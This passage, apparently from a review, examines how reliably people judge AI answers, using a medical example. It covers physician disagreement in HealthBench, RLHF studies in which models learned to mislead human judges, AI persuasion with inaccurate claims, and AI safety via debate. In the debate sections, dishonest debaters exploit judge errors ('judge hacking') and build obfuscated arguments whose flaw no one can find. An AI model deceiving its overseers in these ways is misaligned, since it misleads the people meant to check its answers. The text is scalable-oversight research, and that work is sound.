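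The physicians in HealthBench passed 77% of the responses, which makes agreement easier. Two people who each pass 77% at random would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36 on a rough calculation. Agreement between physicians measured by macro F1, which gives equal weight to passes and failures, ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes, where 1 would be perfect.

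Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so retraining a few harsh or lenient graders would probably do little to reduce the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Some of that remainder could be inconsistency by individual physicians, but how much is unknown because no physician graded the same case twice.

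For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group process had already labelled the kind of uncertainty in the user's question.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only unsettled medicine | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information was associated with about twice as much disagreement among HealthBench graders, but unsettled medicine made no detectable difference, probably because graders did not have to say what the right treatment was. Two cardiologists who disagree about whether a man should stop his anticoagulant can still agree that a draft admits the evidence is uncertain. The results for different types of criteria fit this explanation, since disagreement was lowest on hedging (19.2%) and highest on whether the response sought enough context (30.0%). Agreement in HealthBench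 therefore shouldn't be read as agreement about medicine. The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Physicians mostly agreed about very good responses and disagreed about borderline ones. Some of this pattern is arithmetical, because the same verdicts determine both how good a response looks and whether the graders disagreed, but a weaker pattern remained after the analysis removed most of that overlap. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, points to a similar problem. Two groups of physicians made 82,500 matched decisions each, and their agreement was substantial but uneven. The hard cases were often plausible responses that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which medicines to avoid. If a draft tells the 78-year-old to "watch for bleeding", one physician may think this covers a blow to the head, while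 another may want the draft to tell him to go to hospital after one.

Unclear criteria make human judgements of answers less reliable. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all. Two raters asked whether an answer is "appropriate" may therefore apply different standards. Using such verdicts as ground truth also weakens tests of AI systems. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work showing that when experts reproduce a reference label only 70% of the time, an AI system's measured agreement with the label can be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

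### When approval and correctness come apart

A person's approval of an answer is useful evidence only if she approves right answers more often than wrong ones. Training can weaken the link between approval and correctness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve confident, well-organised arguments, the model may learn to produce them whether or not its answer is right.

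Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reliably people judge answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models and paid judges. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges had three minutes to decide whether the choice was correct, and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words). In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. After the models were trained with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved.

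| Task and source of the training signal | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's ratings of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, judges went from slightly better than chance to worse than chance. Reduced effort alone does not explain the decline, because judges on the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. That code had fewer separate functions and was harder to read, so the programmers relied more on their own tests. Some incorrect programs passed every test that a judge wrote.

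Wen and colleagues also recorded the judges' confidence, and on the reading task more of them were certain that a wrong answer was right. They caution against treating these figures as true probabilities, and on the programming task the payments did encourage judges to overstate their confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and saying they were unsure earned $2. A judge with an even chance of being right would earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by saying they were unsure. A study of calibration needs payments under which judges earn the most by reporting their actual confidence.

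A more serious challenge concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiments' code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward arguments that sounded good but could reward correct answers only by luck. On the programming task, training also cut short about a third of the prompts.

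Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but kept the passages cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. They accept that optimising for approval can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that a training process with faults such as the cut passages can't show how often ordinary training has that effect.

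The faults matter less for what the experiment shows about people. On the reading task, the judges saw the passages and still approved about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. They had too little time to read everything, but so do many reviewers in a busy clinic. These judges could not reliably tell the arguments for wrong answers from sound ones, whatever made the wrong ones persuasive.

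Doctors' satisfaction with an answer can also be a poor indicator of the quality of its sources. Ben Shitrit and colleagues had five physicians at an Israeli hospital rate responses to real clinical dilemmas in two stages. The physicians first put 25 dilemmas to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a system built for medicine, and knew which system had produced each response. They then submitted 25 new dilemmas and rated four responses to each, three from the same systems and one from a human researcher, without knowing which was which. Median satisfaction with the systems' responses was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (*p* = 0.90).

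Citation quality varied far more than the ratings did. None of OpenEvidence's citations were invented, while 65% of o1's were, yet the physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across the three systems, satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with citation quality. The physicians rated the human researchers' responses somewhat higher for reliability, clarity and new information, but the overall difference could have been due to chance.

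The study did not measure clinical accuracy, so these results don't show that the physicians approved bad medical advice. A response can give sound advice and still cite a paper that doesn't exist. The two stages used different dilemmas, and in the first the physicians questioned the systems themselves, so the match between the stages doesn't show that knowing the source has no effect. MedINT's press release, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), goes beyond the evidence in reporting that satisfaction "did not correlate with factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness". MedINT sells tools for checking medical sources, and some of the study's authors work for its sponsor.

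Few comparable studies let readers separate the effect of an answer's content from the effect of its stated source. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a review of 142 studies, found that 29% explicitly hid the source of the answers from evaluators, and more than half did not report whether they had.

Larger experiments on persuasion come closer to testing whether people notice false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the public discussed UK policy by text with an AI system or a person. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions and had prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6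 points more than the debaters did.

There is no ground truth for whether a policy is good, so a change of opinion does not count as an error. But the persuaders' factual claims can be checked, and an automated process did this by searching the web. People could barely tell honest persuaders from dishonest ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as likely to leave people feeling that they had learned a lot.

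The AI systems' advantage seems to come largely from how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited them to roughly the debaters' length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. That suggests a clinic should be wary of long drafts, although the experiment did not test whether shorter messages made people better at spotting errors. The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. This is somewhat reassuring in politics but not in medicine, where a reviewer may approve a draft within minutes of reading it.

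### What expertise adds

There is a strong case for using better-qualified judges on questions with settled answers. GPQA, a test that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023, contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

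That gap is so large partly because question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts could answer and outsiders could not. Still, half an hour with a search engine clearly did not make up for years of training. The experts also got about a third of the questions wrong, and language models have since outscored them on this test. An expert who would get a question wrong may not notice when a model gets it wrong too.

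Experts also have to use their expertise. The physicians in the Israeli study could have looked up o1's citations and would have found that many did not exist, but the rating task did not require it. Wen and colleagues' programmers could run code and still approved nearly half of the trained model's incorrect programs. In the persuasion experiments, the AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue beforehand and by 7.0 points among those who knew less, so knowledge gave only partial protection.

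Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less on cases within their own specialty. This is only weak evidence that specialists grade no more consistently than other doctors, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, and wrong guesses could easily have hidden a real effect.

How much a specialist would help the 78-year-old depends on which part of his draft answer she is checking.

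| Statement in the draft | Would a more expert reviewer help? |
|---|---|
| "Your antifungal tablets are safe with this drug." | Yes, a pharmacist knows this or knows where to look |
| "A recent trial supports this advice." | A little, but any reviewer can check whether the trial exists |
| "Falls are not a reason to stop." | Partly, since cardiologists know the studies but may read them differently |
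| "Avoiding a stroke matters more than avoiding a bleed." | No, because the answer depends on what he fears more |

A cardiologist judging the statement about falls can rule out bad readings of the evidence, but even a more senior one can't supply evidence that nobody has collected. Two cardiologists may disagree about the statement on strokes and bleeds without either making an error, if one would accept more bleeding to prevent a stroke and the other would not. The rule that judges' average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that each question has one correct verdict.

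## Debate before a human judge

A doctor who reads one fluent argument for a draft answer has to find its weak points alone. A second model, arguing for a different answer, could point them out to her. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
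4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model wins, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One model's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate whether a patient on warfarin can use miconazole gel. Alice says that he can, because the gel stays in the mouth. Bob says that the body absorbs some of it, and Alice replies that the amount is too small to matter. Bob then quotes the gel's leaflet, which warns against using it with warfarin. A nurse judging the debate can understand that warning even if she knows nothing about how the body breaks down warfarin.

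The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing every relevant consideration. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two models recommend a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska. Holding her to her first answer keeps the debate short. If both debaters are skilled enough to choose their strongest replies, one exchange is evidence about all the exchanges they could have had. Similarly, an amateur who couldn't say which moves in a game of Go were good can still learn from counting the score at the end.

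Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly as a way to train models. Once trained, a model could answer without debating. A clinic might instead use debate to choose an answer to a live question, with a doctor reading the arguments. Evidence that readers pick the right side supports this use, but it doesn't show that training on debates produces honest models.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question the model. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position. Consultancy is harsher, though, because an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend a falsehood.

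### Why an honest debater might win

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The argument for it has five steps:

1. A false answer needs a flaw somewhere in its support.
2. An equally able opponent can find the flaw.
3. The debaters can narrow their dispute to a step small enough for the judge to check.
4. The judge recognises the flaw when she sees it.
5. Honesty is therefore the best strategy, and a model trained to win will learn it.

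An answer may be false because it omits something. A debater who argues that the 78-year-old should stop his anticoagulant can truthfully quote the registry's bleeding rates for people who fall, and the opponent then has to add the clotting rates. This is easy with two facts, but many medical judgements combine a dozen pieces of weak evidence, and a debate that follows one line of argument may not show their combined weight. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence, with a level of confidence for each point, and let the other challenge any part of it. They expect this to work when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition, and are unsure about other cases.

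Two copies of one model are equally able, which keeps the debate fair. But they are also likely to make the same mistakes, as the two doctors who approved the gel did. Both copies may then recommend the gel in step 2, and the nurse would see them agree on a dangerous answer.

Some evidence suggests that training models to win debates helps the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate copies of themselves about long reading passages. Model judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. They showed no such improvement when models were trained as consultants, which try to persuade a judge without an opponent present. This fits the worry that training for human approval can make models more persuasive without making them more correct. But the judges were models, and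 human judges may be misled in different ways.

### What a perfect judge could decide

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that debate could greatly widen the range of questions a judge can decide. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and the questions it can decide depend on who helps it. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for what is practical to compute.

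| Help the judge receives | What she can decide | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions she can answer alone | P |
| One model offers an answer with supporting evidence | Questions whose answers she can check | NP |
| One model makes a claim and another replies once | Questions where a good claim survives every reply | Σ₂P |
| Two models alternate, with more turns for longer questions | Everything solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

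In symbols, Alice can win a debate about question *q* with perfect play when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Alice can win if she has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever reply *x*₁ Bob makes, she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until the judge *H* accepts her case. Every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form, with a suitable judge and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is thought to be far larger than P or NP, and it includes perfect play in any board game of limited length.

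Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are six primes from 0 to 15, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob makes her split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one of them must be false, and Bob points to it. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
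|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check a few sums and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each step halves the numbers that remain, so a dispute about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers (more than a million million million million million) would take only 100 steps.

The theorem assumes a judge who never errs, and even a tiny error can make it fail. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Alice overstates the total by one, and at every split she adds the extra prime to the half that contains 91. All her other counts are true, so Bob can challenge only the half with 91 in it. After 100 halvings the judge looks at 91, agrees that it is prime and declares Alice the winner. Exploiting a judge's errors in this way is called judge hacking. A judge's error rate on randomly chosen questions is therefore a poor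 predictor of her reliability in debate, because a capable liar can steer the argument towards a question she gets wrong.

Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' skill would be the main limit on what debate can achieve, but they don't know whether people are above it. In one of their thought experiments, a debate about a proof thousands of pages long comes down to a single inference about "free functors". The judge, who doesn't know what a free functor is, has to decide whether the inference follows from the statements before it. Judges tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, which no perfect algorithm would do.

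"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and revealed one pixel at a time, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They couldn't lie about the pixels but could choose misleading ones. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six chosen in debate. Its accuracy in debate was only 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. A human judge should likewise be wary of a debater whose answer changes during the argument.

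### Flaws that neither debater can find

The theorem also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob needs to know which half contains the false count. He can work this out for 16 numbers, but it is far harder for 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, and real models have limited time.

A dishonest debater can exploit that limit with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a chain of 100 plausible steps. Bob has good independent evidence that the conclusion is wrong, so he knows that at least one step fails, but he can't tell which. If there is one bad step and he picks a step at random for the judge to examine, he has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge examines a sound step and concludes that Alice is right.

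The judge can't solve this by believing Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about every long, true argument and would win all of those debates. Narrowing a dispute to one checkable step helps only if somebody knows which step to check. Alice doesn't need to know where her own argument fails. She only has to make it so complicated that finding the error takes far more work than creating it.

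*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes the aim of later theoretical work as a protocol in which an honest model can beat a dishonest one without needing more computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed one in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses one probability and argues that it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something the judge can assess.

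The estimator can now cast doubt on the argument without finding the flaw. If it expects about one error in the 100 steps but can't say where, it can give each step a 99% probability of being correct. If the steps are independent, the probability that they are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. The prover can't easily attack these estimates because it doesn't know which step is bad, so it can't show that 99% is wrong for any particular step.

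According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the protocol ensures that an honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to its opponent's, under stability assumptions. Roughly, stability means that small changes in the estimated probabilities must not overturn the conclusion. The 100-step chain fails this condition badly. If each step has a probability of 99.99% instead of 99%, the probability of the whole argument rises from 37% to 99%, and few people or models could tell those two levels of confidence in a step apart. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that can survive small errors, such as one with several independent lines of support. It may be unable to establish a true conclusion that depends on a long, delicate chain of reasoning, and the theorem gives no reason to think that hard medical questions always have sturdier arguments.

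### Experiments with people, 2022 to 2024

The main experiments with human judges used models that are now several generations old, but the results about people are still relevant because human judges have not changed.

The earliest results were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues published two studies in 2022 on hard reading-comprehension questions. In one, people who knew the text wrote arguments for both a correct and an incorrect answer. Judges who hadn't read the full text did no better with these arguments than without them, although hand-picked extracts from the text did help. The other study added a second round in which each side answered its opponent, but the judges' accuracy still didn't improve. Both debates were short and fixed, so the judges couldn't ask about points that puzzled them.

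In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let judges ask questions and decide when to end the debate. The 19 participants, who served as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. They debated questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters, which most people had answered incorrectly when given only 45 seconds to look at the story. Debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the short extracts that the debaters chose to quote. The platform marked genuine quotations so that debaters could not pass off invented ones as real.

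Judges first stated how likely they thought each answer was. The two debaters then wrote their opening statements simultaneously, and everyone took turns after that. Each debater had 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which could be quotation. A consultant had twice as much space, so that judges received the same amount of argument per round under both procedures. The study also tested GPT-4 as a debater and as a consultant, always with human judges.

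| Who argued, and how | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

A lower calibration error is better. Some questions had faulty or arguable answers, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a judge with full knowledge would have reached about 92.5% accuracy.

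The ten-point advantage of debate between people over consultancy is encouraging but uncertain. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after data collection began, and the group of participants changed over that period. They ran partial checks for these differences, but random assignment from the start would have been better.

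Debate seems to have helped mainly by making deception harder. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much less effective at deceiving them, and judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). That may be why debate did not improve on consultancy with GPT-4, since an opponent adds little when the judge can already detect the deception. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much useful text as the human debaters and often repeated itself.

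Consultancy left judges overconfident. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who stated 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges of human consultancies averaged a worse score, −1.24, even though they were right 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for extra rounds, but with four rounds on average, the penalty accounts for 0.2 at most. Confident mistakes probably lowered the average more. A judge who always claims to be 95% sure and is right 74% of the time would score about −1.18 before any penalty. In debates between people, the average was −0.89, but judges with at least 95% confidence were still right only 88% of the time.

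The researchers also read the sessions in which the judge chose wrongly. Each of the two human conditions had about two dozen such sessions, so the percentages are rough. A single error could have several causes.

| What went wrong | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | Not applicable |
| The honest side left out important evidence | 20% | 46% |
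| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| The dishonest side exploited a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |

One possible remedy for the errors in debates is to require judges to read at least one more round after the first, or after they change their minds, which would give the honest side a chance to respond. Better debaters might make fewer omissions, but they might also be better liars, and the experiment can't show which effect would be larger. There may also be strong dishonest strategies that a university debating team never discovered.

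In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested stronger model debaters on the same kind of question, with 21 human judges. The judges reached 88% accuracy with debates between language models, compared with 60% without the text or any debate. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, which suggests that GPT-4's poor results in the New York study were at least partly due to weak arguing. As in the New York study, debate worked better than consultancy.

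Judges in the New York study rarely started with an opinion. Their initial estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, as expected when the question concerns a story they have never read. Doctors who judge medical answers will often start with a firm view, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measures judges' prior beliefs.

### Hidden texts and missing skills

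Both successful experiments relied on information asymmetry, a design in which the debaters can read a source text that the judge can't. This is a convenient stand-in for a model that knows more than its overseer. It also makes debate look better than it may be elsewhere, because every genuine extract gives the judge information she lacked. Part of debate's benefit could come from these extracts rather than the arguments. The first study by Parrish and colleagues suggests this, since its judges were helped by the extracts but not by the arguments.

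A judge who can't see a story could answer the question if she were given the story to read. Most overseers who need help couldn't answer their questions just by reading the source. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experiments, which people can't check if they don't understand the science. The pharmacist who opens the Swiss study of recurrent fallers can read all of it, but she may have trouble judging whether its statistical adjustment was sensible, and another quotation from the study won't help with that.

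Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks, as well as on questions about texts hidden from the judge. Their judges were weaker language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when there was a hidden text but had mixed results otherwise. This suggests that part of debate's success in the reading experiments depended on their design. Kenton and colleagues tested debate only as a way to reach answers, but remained optimistic about it as a training method.

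*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt by a New York University team to test debate with judges who were much less skilled than the debaters. People with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while models argued for the right or wrong answer. The team dropped the project in that form after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wouldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. This problem also limits what earlier tests with assigned liars can show. If a model lies badly because its developers trained it to be honest, a judge's success in catching it is little evidence of how she would do against a capable deceiver.

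More recent work with model judges has given conflicting results. In a coding test with GPT-5, Elasky and Nakasako found that a judge endorsed 30% of incorrect solutions when it saw only the proposed solutions, 39% after two separate consultancies, and 90% after a debate. The arguments did not measurably help the judge. Any improvement over answering alone came from seeing a stronger model's answers.

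*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports better results on code, logic and mathematics. Debate improved on consultancy when the judge was capable enough, in pairings such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. In this version, though, one model proposed an answer and a critic decided whether to agree. The researchers accepted in the comments under the paper that this is not adversarial debate. The result is relevant to a clinic that wants a second opinion to catch honest mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about a model that is trying to win with a false answer.

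The judge's ability also matters in other model experiments. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) ran debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while stronger debaters fared about the same as weaker ones. The paper assumed that both debaters would try to win, so its results don't cover collusion.

In nearly all of these experiments, the debaters could write whatever they liked within a length limit. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. A free-form debater can avoid an awkward question by changing the subject, whereas in prover-estimator debate, which has mathematical guarantees, the prover must base its case on particular claims with particular probabilities. Results from free-form debate therefore do not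 directly test prover-estimator debate, and its theorem gives no assurance to a nurse reading two free-form essays.

### Questions without a single right answer

Every question in the New York study came with an answer marked as correct, but the debaters rated 10% of them as totally ambiguous or arguable. The judges could settle these by guessing which answer the question's author had in mind. A judge couldn't do this for the man with the blood thinner, because he wrote his own question and nobody has an answer key for it.

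Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether the patient should stop taking the drug. Alice says he should, because he has fallen twice and a bleed could kill him. Bob says he should continue, because patients who fall have more clots as well as more bleeds. Alice replies that those figures can't show what would happen to him if he stopped. Bob accepts this but argues that the drug probably prevents more disabling strokes than it causes serious bleeds. Alice agrees and gives a rough ratio of strokes prevented to bleeds caused, but says he would still rather risk the stroke. They now disagree only about what he would prefer.

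A cardiologist judging the debate now has no flaw to find. If she declares a winner, she is substituting her own fear of strokes or bleeds for the patient's. The debate is still useful because it has replaced "Should I stop?" with a question he can consider: how many bleeds would he accept to avoid one stroke? She also knows which estimate to check before she asks him.

The rules can discourage that outcome. Only one debater can win, so Alice has little reason to concede that the rest is up to the patient if she might persuade the cardiologist to choose her side. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank, and Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. The reward has to be limited, because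 a debater who could win every time by declaring the question unanswerable would be useless. A judge will notice if a debater does this constantly, but she may miss cases where a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't.

Other changes to the rules could help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge can find both debaters correct or both incorrect, and states a confidence for each verdict. This would suit a case in which Alice interprets "blood thinner" as aspirin and Bob interprets it as an anticoagulant. Each could be right about a different drug, but their debate would not reveal which one is in the man's cupboard. A mediating model might notice the misunderstanding sooner because it has no side to defend.

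Michael and colleagues suggest letting debaters gather information from the judge before they commit to an answer. If the judge is the user, the debaters could ask him which drug he takes and what he is most afraid of. Michael and colleagues also warn that debaters might use these questions to manipulate the judge into a framing that favors their side. Alice could ask the man whether he wants to risk bleeding into his brain the next time he trips on the stairs, and Bob could ask whether he wants to spend his last years unable to speak. Both questions describe real dangers, and his answer may depend on which he hears first.

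## Prior beliefs, biases and panels of judges

The case for debate assumes that a judge recognises a flaw once somebody points it out, but an honest debater can expose a flaw and still lose. A cardiologist who has told patients for twenty years that falls are no reason to stop an anticoagulant may look harder for mistakes in evidence against that advice than in evidence for it. A nurse with no view of her own may side with whichever debater sounds more like a specialist.

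Earlier experiments mostly avoided the problem of prior beliefs because the questions were about stories the judges had never read. More recent experiments use judges who already have an opinion, deliberately slanted arguments, or several judges instead of one.

### Judges with firm opinions

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs and discount information that doesn't. Even a correct belief can mislead a judge in this way. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who rightly believes that masks help against COVID-19 but may still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

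Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question both copies. In consultancies, one copy argued for an assigned answer. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

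| Judges' prior belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points from the starting level for both mainstream judges, who already accepted the scientific consensus, and sceptical ones. The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical judges, but those figures are the gaps between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy. The gap is wider for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. For sceptical judges, the gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2).

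The consultancy results also show that stubbornness was not the main problem. When a consultant argued for a false answer against a judge who had started with the right one, the judge gave it up in 51% of sessions. The rate was 61% for mainstream judges and 39% for sceptical ones. Judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since 75% changed their answer when the consultant was right and they were wrong.

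As confirmation bias would predict, debate corrected fewer of the judges who were more confident in a wrong answer. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, it corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with strong confidence. A cardiologist with a firm but mistaken view is probably closer to the last group. Judges' confidence was more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

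Because the debaters cited sources, some of the benefit may have come from the evidence rather than from the debate itself. The human results also cover only one subject. Rahman and colleagues tested claims about climate change as well, but only with model judges.

### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* looks at beliefs about science that few people follow. These are weaker than beliefs about COVID-19, which most people had years to form. Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote a hundred pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten topics such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will easily believe that American policy in the 1970s only supported exploratory research. In fact, the United States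 banned supersonic passenger flights, constraining an existing market.

The analysis covers 507 people across five conditions. Each person first gave a general belief about the topic, then chose between two specific statements and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. In the main debate condition, participants read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. Participants in the consultancy condition could question a single copy. The debaters' advantage was greater knowledge, not access to a hidden source text.

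| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
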